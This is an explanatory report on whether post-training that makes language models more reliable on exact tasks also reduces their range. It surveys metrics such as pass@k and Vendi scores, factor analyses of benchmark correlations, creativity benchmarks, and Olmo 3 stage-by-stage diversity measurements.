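# Reliability and Range in Language Models: One Capability or Two Things That Can Be Tuned Apart

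## What do reliability and range mean, and why might they share one capability?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then train it to act as an assistant that gives helpful and correct answers. The second phase makes models much more dependable at exact tasks such as arithmetic and programming. It also tends to make their answers to open questions more alike, and some users complain that models write worse as they code better. Both effects may come from one underlying ability, from training methods that happen to change both reliability and range, or from where developers spend their time and money. The cause affects whether developers can build a dependable model with range, and what they would have to give up to do so.

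### Base models and post-training

The first phase, pre-training, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

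Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to score answers roughly as the judges would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns directly from the judged pairs without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge. The program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards the answers that pass.

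The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a common sequence in which SFT establishes broad, useful behaviour, and preference tuning then makes some answers the model could already give more likely and others less likely. An answer can therefore become very rare without disappearing, and a user who asks only once is very unlikely to see it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only works on tasks where a program can check the answer. A program can't grade a eulogy, so developers who want better open-ended answers use a learned judge. The open training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model for this reason. Training therefore scores exact answers against something close to the truth, but scores open-ended answers using an estimate of taste.

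*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete example from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then took one line of models through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. For the larger version, which has 32 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The team also applied RLVR directly to a smaller base model, so researchers can see what RLVR does without the other stages. Other developers order the stages differently. The model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) went through SFT, then three stages of mostly checkable maths, puzzles and code, then a final stage for chat, style and instruction following. "After post-training" can therefore mean quite different things for two models, and a finding about one post-training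 process may not apply to another.

### Reliability and three kinds of range

Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how often a single attempt is correct or does what the user asked. For example, if someone pastes in a column of expenses and the model gets the total right only on the third try, the correct total is of little use to them unless they can tell which one it is.

Engineers often mean more by "reliability". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these separately from accuracy. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. People who call capable models "unreliable" may therefore be complaining about inconsistency between runs, even as accuracy improves.

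Range is an umbrella word for three properties that people often run together.

Spread is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. If a parent asks a model for ten bedtime stories and all ten are about a shy dragon, the model has little spread.

Open-ended quality is how good a single response is on a task with no one right answer. A condolence letter can be excellent even if the model would write nearly the same letter for everyone.

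Coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. A programmer who runs a model twenty times on a hard bug and keeps the one fix that passes the tests is relying on coverage.

A model could have high quality and no spread if it wrote the same excellent story for every request, or a lot of spread and no quality if it produced random words.

### How researchers measure them

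The usual measure of reliability is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For coverage, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a single problem with success rate p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The figure for a whole benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is the average of this quantity over its problems, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains. Averaging the success rates before applying the formula can badly overstate coverage.

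Suppose model A always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while model B solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, A still scores 50% because it never solves the second problem. B has a 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375 chance of solving each problem at least once, so its pass@4 is about 94%.

B is better if repeated attempts take little time and compute and a program can check them. A may be the safer choice if somebody has to act on every answer, since it always fails on the same tasks. The chance that all four attempts succeed (pass^4) is 50% for A and about 6% for B. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome-consistency score is 1 for A and 0 for B. It averages (2p − 1)^2 over tasks, where p is the chance of solving a task.

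Training can change one of these numbers while barely changing the other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared an Olmo 3 base model with a post-trained descendant on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model solved 56% of problems per attempt and the descendant solved 93%, but both solved at least 94% within sixteen attempts.

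Putting an observed success rate into the pass@k formula gives too low an estimate on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrates. The paper's correction is to generate a larger pool of answers, calculate the chance that k answers drawn from it without replacement are all wrong, and subtract that from one. With 4 correct answers in a pool of 16 and k = 4, the naive formula gives 68% and the corrected one 73%. Two models may also rank differently at four attempts than at a thousand, because at very large k the easy problems are all solved and the result depends on the problems a model almost never gets right.

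To measure spread, researchers give a model the same prompt many times (Karouzos and colleagues use sixteen) and compare the answers. They have to fix the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, because changing it alone changes the spread. Since two answers can make the same point in different words, researchers compare meanings instead of counting shared words. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The simplest score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, which is 0 when they all coincide and about 1 when they have nothing in common.

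*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows a different idea from ecology, the effective number of species. To score n answers, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair (1 means identical) and divides it by n. The table's eigenvalues λ are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like each idea's share of the sample. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16. Eight copies of one story and eight of an unrelated one score 2. Fifteen copies of one story and one unrelated story score about 1.26, which seems right for a nearly uniform sample.

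Average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. When sixteen answers are divided evenly among two, four and then eight unrelated ideas, the average distance goes from 0.53 to 0.80 to 0.93, while the Vendi score doubles each time. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections whose variety they controlled. They advise against average distance, although it is the most common choice, and recommend graph entropy, followed by Vendi. Their rankings shifted somewhat with the embedding model, and results from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences may not apply to sixteen stories, so a fall in spread is more convincing when several measures show it.

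Arithmetic also links reliability to spread. If a question has one right answer, a model that is always right always gives the same answer, so any spread it had before came from mistakes and isn't worth restoring. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using their score alongside a measure of quality. Karouzos and colleagues go further with quality-filtered diversity, which counts spread only among the correct answers. If this measure also falls, the model has lost some of its different ways of answering correctly.

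Open-ended quality is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers ask people, or more often another language model, which of two answers is better, and report how often the tested model wins. The result depends on the judge's preferences, so if these resemble the preferences of the reward model used in training, a high score partly reflects that resemblance.

### The argument for a common basis

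One reason to think reliability and range share an underlying capability is that a model uses the same set of weights for every task. Training on proofs changes the weights the model also uses to write sonnets, so it could change the sonnets too.

Scores on different benchmarks also rise together across models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge and scientific coding to proxies for paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Positive correlations across such different tests suggest that a general ability may underlie the scores.

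The next step in the argument is that narrow training changes behaviour on unrelated tasks. There is little direct evidence of this for range. Karouzos and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning on code alone kept 90% of its base model's spread on code tasks and an average of 88% across fifteen tasks, most of them unrelated to code. The loss was modest, but it extended well beyond code.

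From these steps the argument concludes that a developer cannot tune reliability without moving range.

The steps of this argument are better supported than its conclusion. Shared weights make spillover possible, but they don't show how large it is. Zhu's correlations are between benchmark scores, and none of the twelve benchmarks measures how much a model's answers differ from one another. Release date also accounts for about half the variation in the main common factor, so the correlations may partly reflect newer models being better at most things for many separate reasons. A sibling of the code-trained Olmo 3 model, trained only to follow precise instructions, kept 99% of the base model's spread, so narrow training evidently doesn't always have broad effects. Even when it does, a developer might be able to restore the spread by adding something to the training.

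The bigger gap in this explanation is that more of a shared ability should improve both reliability and range, whereas the complaint is that one improves at the expense of the other. Something else must cause the trade-off. Data, computing power or room in the model may be limited, so using more for one leaves less for the other. Or training may reward behavior that reduces range, such as settling on the safest answer every time.

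A positive correlation across models doesn't rule such a trade-off out, either. Better decathletes tend to be better at most events, yet muscle that an athlete puts on for the shot put is a burden in the 1,500 metres. A toy calculation makes the same point. Suppose a model's exact score is a + s and its open-ended score is a − s, where a is general ability and s is how far the developer tilted training towards exact tasks. For any given a, every point gained on one score is a point lost on the other. If a and s vary independently across models, the correlation between the two scores is

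(Var a − Var s) / (Var a + Var s).

This reaches 0.79 when s varies about 12% as much as a. Reliability and range can have a strong positive correlation across models even if every model has a strict trade-off between them. Detecting that trade-off requires comparing versions of the same model before and after a known change.

### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the shared-capability explanation, reliability and range draw on the same ability. If the strong form of this explanation is true, attempts to change one without changing the other should fail. The explanation is most plausible for open-ended quality and coverage, where a more able model ought to do better. It explains much less about spread, since a very able writer could produce ten different good stories or the same one ten times.

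On the shared-pressure explanation, the abilities are separable, but common training methods happen to change both at once. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, gives several reasons this might happen, including that preference tuning suppresses quirks by averaging over many people's tastes, and that other goals easily crowd out style because it is hard to measure. If this explanation is right, the loss of range should depend on the training method and data, and a different objective should restore range with little loss of correctness.

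On the limited-effort explanation, range suffers because developers put their data, computing power and attention elsewhere. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explained GPT-5.2's weak writing this way in January 2026, saying that most of the effort had gone into reasoning and coding and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another" (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*). The Interconnects essay adds that there is little money in good prose, and that no company is ready to give up maths or coding ability for slightly better writing. This assumes that improving writing would weaken maths or coding, which is the point in dispute.

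The explanations differ most clearly over what should happen when a developer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| What the developer changes | Shared capability | Shared pressure | Limited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains harder on exact tasks only | Open-ended quality and coverage rise too | Range falls if the method narrows answers, and holds if it does not | Range stands still while exact scores climb |
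| Spends more on open-ended tasks, with the same methods | Both kinds of task improve | Quality may improve, but spread stays low | Range recovers |
| Changes the training objective, with the same budget and data | Range and reliability still move together | Range recovers and reliability mostly holds | Little changes |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company short of time may keep using a method that narrows answers because replacing it would take work, so the pressure persists because of limited effort. Different kinds of range may also have different causes. Neglect could plausibly explain mediocre prose in a model whose makers were busy with code. It is a less plausible explanation when a model's answers have become more alike than its base model's, since an ability that nobody touched should have stayed roughly where pre-training left it.

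## Are models that do better on exact tasks also better at open-ended ones?

Models that solve more maths and coding problems also tend to earn higher marks for stories, jokes and ideas. Researchers see this when they compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks and check which scores rise together. Their main tool is factor analysis, which grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's observation in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

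### How factor analysis works

The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the researcher first rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the scores differ). The researcher then calculates the correlation r between each pair of columns. The value of r is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

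If most correlations are high, a single number per model can summarize much of the table. The best such number is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. The variance of that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, λ₁. The second eigenvalue is the variance of the best weighted sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each of the K columns has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to K, and the first one's share of the total is λ₁/K.

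With two benchmarks the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the first dimension "explains" 1.5/2 = 75% of the variance. When K benchmarks all correlate equally,

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r.

With ten benchmarks, the correlation must be about 0.72 to reach the same 75%, so a percentage of this kind means little unless the number of benchmarks is also given.

This simple version is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also allows for noise and variation specific to one benchmark. It gives each benchmark a loading. When there is only one factor, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, so "one factor explains 75% of the variance" means that the squared loadings average 0.75. This percentage describes how models differ from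 one another. It doesn't mean that three quarters of a model's ability is general, or that some component inside the model corresponds to the factor.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest eigenvalue somewhat above 1, so researchers use a check called parallel analysis. They generate many random tables of the same size, or shuffle the real one many times, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random ones.

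### The general factor in exact tasks

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance overall. It explained 89% of the variance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (loading 0.94, the highest), and 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (0.77, the lowest). The other eight benchmarks cover areas such as maths, programming, long documents and tool use. None of the ten tests writing, so the result shows that exact skills tend to go together, but not whether models with those skills also have more range.

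Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with a mean of 0.82. (One passage gives the number of benchmarks as six, but the paper lists eight by name, and eight benchmarks make 28 pairs.) In a partly different set of six benchmarks, all 15 correlations were also positive, but the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, was only 0.04.

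As with Zhu's correlations, part of this agreement reflects newer models being better at most things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that samples spanning many years inflate such figures. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one exact task therefore usually do so on the others.

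The "fall" in the paper's title refers to a weakening of the general factor. The first component explained 92% of the variance on those five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 64% among models released after September 2024. Krakauer's interpretation is that companies used to take the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 64% comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and no second factor passed that test in any group large enough to run it on. Saturation could also explain some of the fall. Once most good models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks.

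After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between abilities, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to be offset by lower ones. Five quantities with equal variances and a fixed sum have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even if there is no trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53), which suggests some specialisation beyond the general factor.

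### Size and company priorities

Model size could also make scores rise together. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined whether benchmark scores measure the abilities that people take them to measure. The data covered 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of weights in each model. Size therefore accounts for a fair part of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains.

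The thesis also makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then built a model in which ability depends on size and scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near guessing level and near the maximum. In this model, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%. However, a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to have caused the split, with size contributing little. How "general" a factor looks can thus depend on which curve the analyst assumes the scores follow.

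What companies choose to work on also affects which tasks their models do well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a broad collection of benchmarks explained about half the variance, less than in the smaller collections above. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at operating software over many steps and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that the pattern fits Anthropic's public priorities.

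The same analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for each separately. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, because a company with plenty of money raises all the scores either way. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The deep world corresponds to the shared-capability explanation, while the contingent world is compatible with the limited-effort explanation, since an ability that nobody pays for would fall behind.

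### A single creativity factor

Most of the benchmarks in these studies have right answers. To compare models on creative tasks, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) screened 3,101 papers for *AGC-Bench*, found 497 creativity benchmarks, and tested 83 models released from 2024 to 2026 on 67 text datasets. The datasets fall into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. One task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Another asks how to free a misaligned desk drawer using household objects such as a keyring, a hand towel and an ice cube tray.

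Each model answered up to 50 items per dataset, with its extended reasoning mode off by default. The team kept each original paper's scoring method. Where that method used an AI judge, two of three judge models rated each answer, and a statistical correction adjusted for lenient and harsh judges. The team then averaged the results within each domain to produce a table of 83 models by six domains.

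A model that is good at humour is usually good at scientific ideas as well. One creativity factor explained 81.5% of the variance across the six domains, and every domain had a loading between 0.87 and 0.94 on it. The factor's eigenvalue was 4.89, above the threshold of 1.53 from random tables, and the other five eigenvalues were 0.47 or less.

To compare this with exact ability, the team used puzzles in which a string of letters changes according to a rule and the model has to apply the same rule to another string. The puzzles use scrambled alphabets, so memorised patterns help little. Psychologists call this ability fluid reasoning. The overall creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the puzzle scores and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, which the team used as a measure of general knowledge. When the team removed the part of each domain score that the puzzle score predicted and repeated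 the analysis, one factor still explained 76.8% of the variance. Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity in language models is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from both.

The control for reasoning is weaker than it sounds. A correlation of 0.55 means that the puzzles account for about 30% of the variation in creativity ranks (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Much of the other 70% could be general capability that letter puzzles don't test. Across 74 models, the creativity score had a correlation of 0.77 with a broader measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 0.78 with an index of coding tests, and 0.53 with an index of maths tests. Among 42 models with published sizes, its correlation with the total number of weights was 0.69. Creative scores are about as closely tied to general capability as many exact benchmarks are to each other.

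Some evidence suggests that the creativity score measures more than general competence. The team asked models to rate 1,862 pieces of creative work that people had already rated. Models with higher creativity scores agreed more with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.66), and the partial correlation was still 0.34 after controlling for reasoning and knowledge. On a smaller set of tasks, telling models to be creative also changed their scores much more than turning on their reasoning mode did.

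### Quality or spread?

Nearly all of these scores apply to one answer at a time. Of the 78 datasets in the full release, 11 of which include images, 58 use formulas such as an exact match or word overlap with a reference answer, 19 use an AI judge's rating, and one uses distance in meaning. The ten-words task rewards variety, but only within one answer, so a model could give everyone the same ten words and still get full marks. AGC-Bench therefore measures what this report calls open-ended quality, not spread.

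Some overlap with exact tasks also comes from how the benchmarks were selected. A benchmark could qualify by asking models to judge creative work instead of producing it, and such judgements can have a correct answer. This probably raises the correlation with exact ability somewhat, but it can't be the main source of the creativity factor. When the team analysed the formula-scored and judge-scored datasets separately, one factor dominated in each, explaining 73.6% and 85.5% of the variance respectively.

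A model's rank evidently depends a lot on whether the scoring rewards doing the task well or doing it unusually. To compare models with people, the team gave both groups five tasks and used embedding models to score each response for novelty and diversity. Eighty models had scores on both this test and the earlier one, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.56. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th place to last, while Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, rose from 69th to third. The five tasks were also less correlated with one another than the six domains were, with average correlations of roughly 0.26 and about 0.8, calculated from the reported consistency figures. Some of that gap is noise, because a single task is a rougher measure than an average over many datasets.

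*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division using a different design. It tested 17 models on eight tasks from three domains: divergent thinking (producing many different ideas), creative writing, and logical reasoning. The measures covered quality, novelty (how far an answer departs from the usual ones) and diversity (how widely the answers range). Strength in one domain or dimension rarely carried over to another, and measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with the rest. Quality and diversity were more consistent across domains.

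The leading models in that study beat smaller open ones by about 15% on creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues observe that post-training has focused much less on divergent thinking, which fits the limited-effort explanation. The result also fits the shared-pressure explanation, because training that favours expected answers would cancel out a larger model's advantage on tasks that reward unexpected ones. CreativityPrism comes closer to measuring spread than AGC-Bench does, although several of its diversity metrics also measure variety within one response, such as a list of ten nouns.

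One study reports a single creativity factor and the other reports fragments, but they may not disagree much. AGC-Bench averages about eleven datasets per domain before it calculates any correlations, and averaging cancels out the quirks of individual datasets. Suppose any two creativity datasets have a correlation of only 0.3. The average of eleven datasets will then have a correlation with the average of another eleven of

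(11 × 0.3) / (1 + 10 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83.

Scores on single tasks can be weakly correlated even when one factor dominates the domain averages. CreativityPrism also covers only 17 models. With that few, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.79, so the weaker correlations it reports are imprecise.

The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. Lu, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether four automatic measures of creativity, including an AI judge and a count of phrases that also appear on the web, could tell creative examples from uncreative ones. They found limited consistency between the measures and between domains. I would put most weight on the finding that general capability and the quality of single creative answers rise together across models, since it holds under two kinds of scoring and with many models. The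 link between general capability and novelty is much weaker. Few of these comparisons include the spread between repeated answers, and none include coverage.

### Why a correlation across models cannot settle the matter

Suppose a company tunes three models of different sizes for exactness. In this invented example, tuning raises each model's exact score by 15 points and lowers its open-ended score by 10.

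| Model | Exact score before | Open-ended score before | Exact score after | Open-ended score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Large | 70 | 75 | 85 | 65 |

The company releases only the tuned versions, so a public leaderboard shows only the last two columns. In those columns, every 20 extra points on exact tasks come with 15 extra points on open-ended ones, a correlation of 1. Training for exactness made all three models worse at open-ended tasks, but someone who saw only the leaderboard might conclude that it improves writing, or at least does no harm.

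The correlation doesn't show the loss because it compares each score with the average. Taking 10 points off every model's score also lowers the average by 10, so the comparison doesn't change. If tuning had instead added 10 open-ended points to each model, the correlation would still be 1. Controlling for size doesn't reveal the loss either, because all three models received the same tuning and size accounts for every remaining difference.

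Users can also reach opposite conclusions from accurate observations, depending on which models they compare. Someone who moves from the tuned medium model to the tuned large one sees open-ended scores rise from 50 to 65. Someone who had early access to the untuned medium model and then received the tuned version sees them fall from 60 to 50.

The trade-off would be easier to see in real data if companies tuned models of the same size by different amounts and published all the results. The most heavily tuned models would then have the highest scores on exact tasks and the lowest on open-ended ones. Companies rarely publish such results, and the models in a benchmark table usually differ in size, data and training method.

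### Do newer models write worse?

Comparing successive versions from one company may avoid this problem, and complaints about writing usually make that comparison. At a developer event in January 2026, Sam Altman responded to users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal, adding that later GPT-5 versions would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 in February 2025 partly for its writing and natural conversation, while the launch of GPT-5.2 emphasised spreadsheets, presentations and code.

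Altman's limited-effort explanation accounts for writing that stops improving, but not for writing that gets worse. To explain a decline, it also has to assume that developers must redo some of the work on writing for each new model, so that a team without time for it would release a model that writes worse. That is plausible, but it is also the more comfortable explanation for a company, which can easily promise to put more effort into writing.

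Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator instead says that the rewards used to train models on code flatten their style. If this shared-pressure explanation is right, prose should get flatter as coding rewards increase, and any extra work on writing would have to counteract those rewards. The correlation of 0.78 between coding and creativity in AGC-Bench isn't evidence against this explanation, because the three imaginary models also have a high correlation even though tuning harmed the writing of every one.

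User complaints are evidence that some people dislike the newer prose. But they come from people who chose to speak up, and who were often comparing a new model with their memory of an old one on different requests. The complaints about GPT-5.2 were also about prose that was hard to read, so they don't show that its answers had become more alike.

The AGC-Bench leaderboard offers measurements of several 2026 models. Its scores are averages, in standard deviations above or below the mean of the 83 models. The top thirty include several versions from the same families:

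| Family | Creativity score by version |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.1: 0.43; 5.1: 0.64; 5.4: 0.74; 5.5: 0.74 |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 4.5: 0.59; 4.6: 0.58; 4.7: 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | 4: 0.38; 4.5: 0.49; 4.6: 0.48 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 4.7: 0.60; 5: 0.65; 5.1: 0.71 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2: 0.61; K2.5: 0.64; K2.6: 0.49 |

Most new versions match or beat the one before, and the only clear drop is from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. OpenAI's later releases, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, rank second and third overall. On this evidence, newer models have not generally declined in creative ability.

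It is harder to establish whether they *recovered*, because there is no measured dip to recover from. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-4.5 appears in the top thirty, possibly because the team never tested them, but a top-thirty list also leaves out any version that did badly. Small differences deserve caution too. GPT-5.4 scores 0.09 higher than GPT-5.1, and the leaderboard's two entries for Claude Opus 4.6, one of them labelled "fast", differ by 0.08.

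The scores also cover much more than prose. Stories make up 20 of the 67 datasets, and the rest range from jokes to research ideas, so a model could rank higher even as its prose became more tiresome to read.

AI judges might not detect a decline in a model's open-ended writing. Beaty and colleagues tested a scoring model they had trained on a panel's ratings, using 718 short stories written by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the stories by people and by GPT-4 almost identical averages, 2.93 and 2.94. The trained model rated GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher than people's, and an older GPT-based judge rated them 0.83 points higher. If AI judges give higher scores to a polished style that readers find flat, a model's scores can rise while readers like its writing less.

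Blind human ratings of GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same prompts would show whether the writing declined and then recovered. They wouldn't show whether neglect or coding rewards caused any decline, because the releases can differ in their base model and data as well as in their post-training. Separating those causes requires comparing a base model with post-trained versions of that same model.

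## How much variety does post-training remove?

Post-trained models usually give more similar answers than the base models they came from. The loss ranges from almost none in one open model to about two-thirds of the base model's variety in another. Some of this loss is desirable because it removes wrong answers.

### Early evidence

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied each stage of RLHF separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In their summarisation experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning wrote summaries that varied less in wording and meaning than those from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Answers to different prompts also became more alike.

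West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. They compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base models also favoured 7, but the post-trained versions were roughly ten times as far from an even distribution, or more.

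The models also played hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A player who hid perfectly at random would win about 85% of rounds. The larger base model won 76%, a version with only SFT won 53%, and Meta's own post-trained version won 31%. In this game, a model needs to spread its probability across hiding places to do what the user asked, so post-training made it less reliable.

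Some of the spread reappeared when the prompt asked for ten numbers in a single answer. The post-trained models then used the numbers much more evenly, although they avoided the repeats that a truly random sequence contains. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems more original but less pleasant than the post-trained models' poems.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, 2025) compared the answers of different companies' models. The test set contains 26,000 real-world open-ended requests and more than 31,000 human preference judgements, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). The public broadcaster KQED reported that answers from different companies' models were often hard to tell apart, down to their metaphors and punctuation, and that turning up the temperature didn't make them more distinct. Similarity between finished models doesn't show what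 caused it, though, since the companies may, for instance, have pre-trained on much of the same text.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its spread

Olmo 3's developers published its weights at every stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure what each stage of post-training did to the same model. They tested the base model with 7 billion weights and 12 versions of it from three training routes.

The "Think" route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It starts with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, followed by DPO and RLVR. The "Instruct" route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from Think's SFT version and adds a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR. The "RL-Zero" route applies reinforcement learning straight to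 the base model. Its six versions differ in what they were rewarded for and how long they trained.

Every model answered each prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and contested political or moral questions, and most had about 500 prompts. The researchers deleted any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Their main measure of spread was the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change in spread at each stage as a percentage of the base model's spread, averaged over the tasks.

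| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct started from the Think version, which had already fallen from 100% to 38%. Its second round of SFT therefore restored 24 points of spread, bringing it to 62%. Since both rounds used SFT, this is the study's best evidence that the training examples matter as much as the method. But the experiment isn't clean, because the second round also dropped the written reasoning, and retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects.

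DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose by that stage. If so, the order of the stages affects which one seems to cause the loss, and DPO will seem to cause more of it in a study that starts from a broad SFT model than in one that starts from a narrow model.

Results on other measures are more mixed. The Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set of answers contains, fell from an average of about 3.4 for sixteen base-model answers to about 1.8 for sixteen from the final models. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the average distance. Variety of wording often increased. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two of its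 stories might share so few phrases that a reader comparing them line by line would miss how similar the plots are. A measure of whether answers contradict each other hardly changed for those stories (1.16 before, 1.12 after).

The sampling temperature doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers ran every model at 0.6. The base model had about 14% more spread at 1.0, the temperature its developers recommend, so people who use that setting would see a somewhat larger gap.

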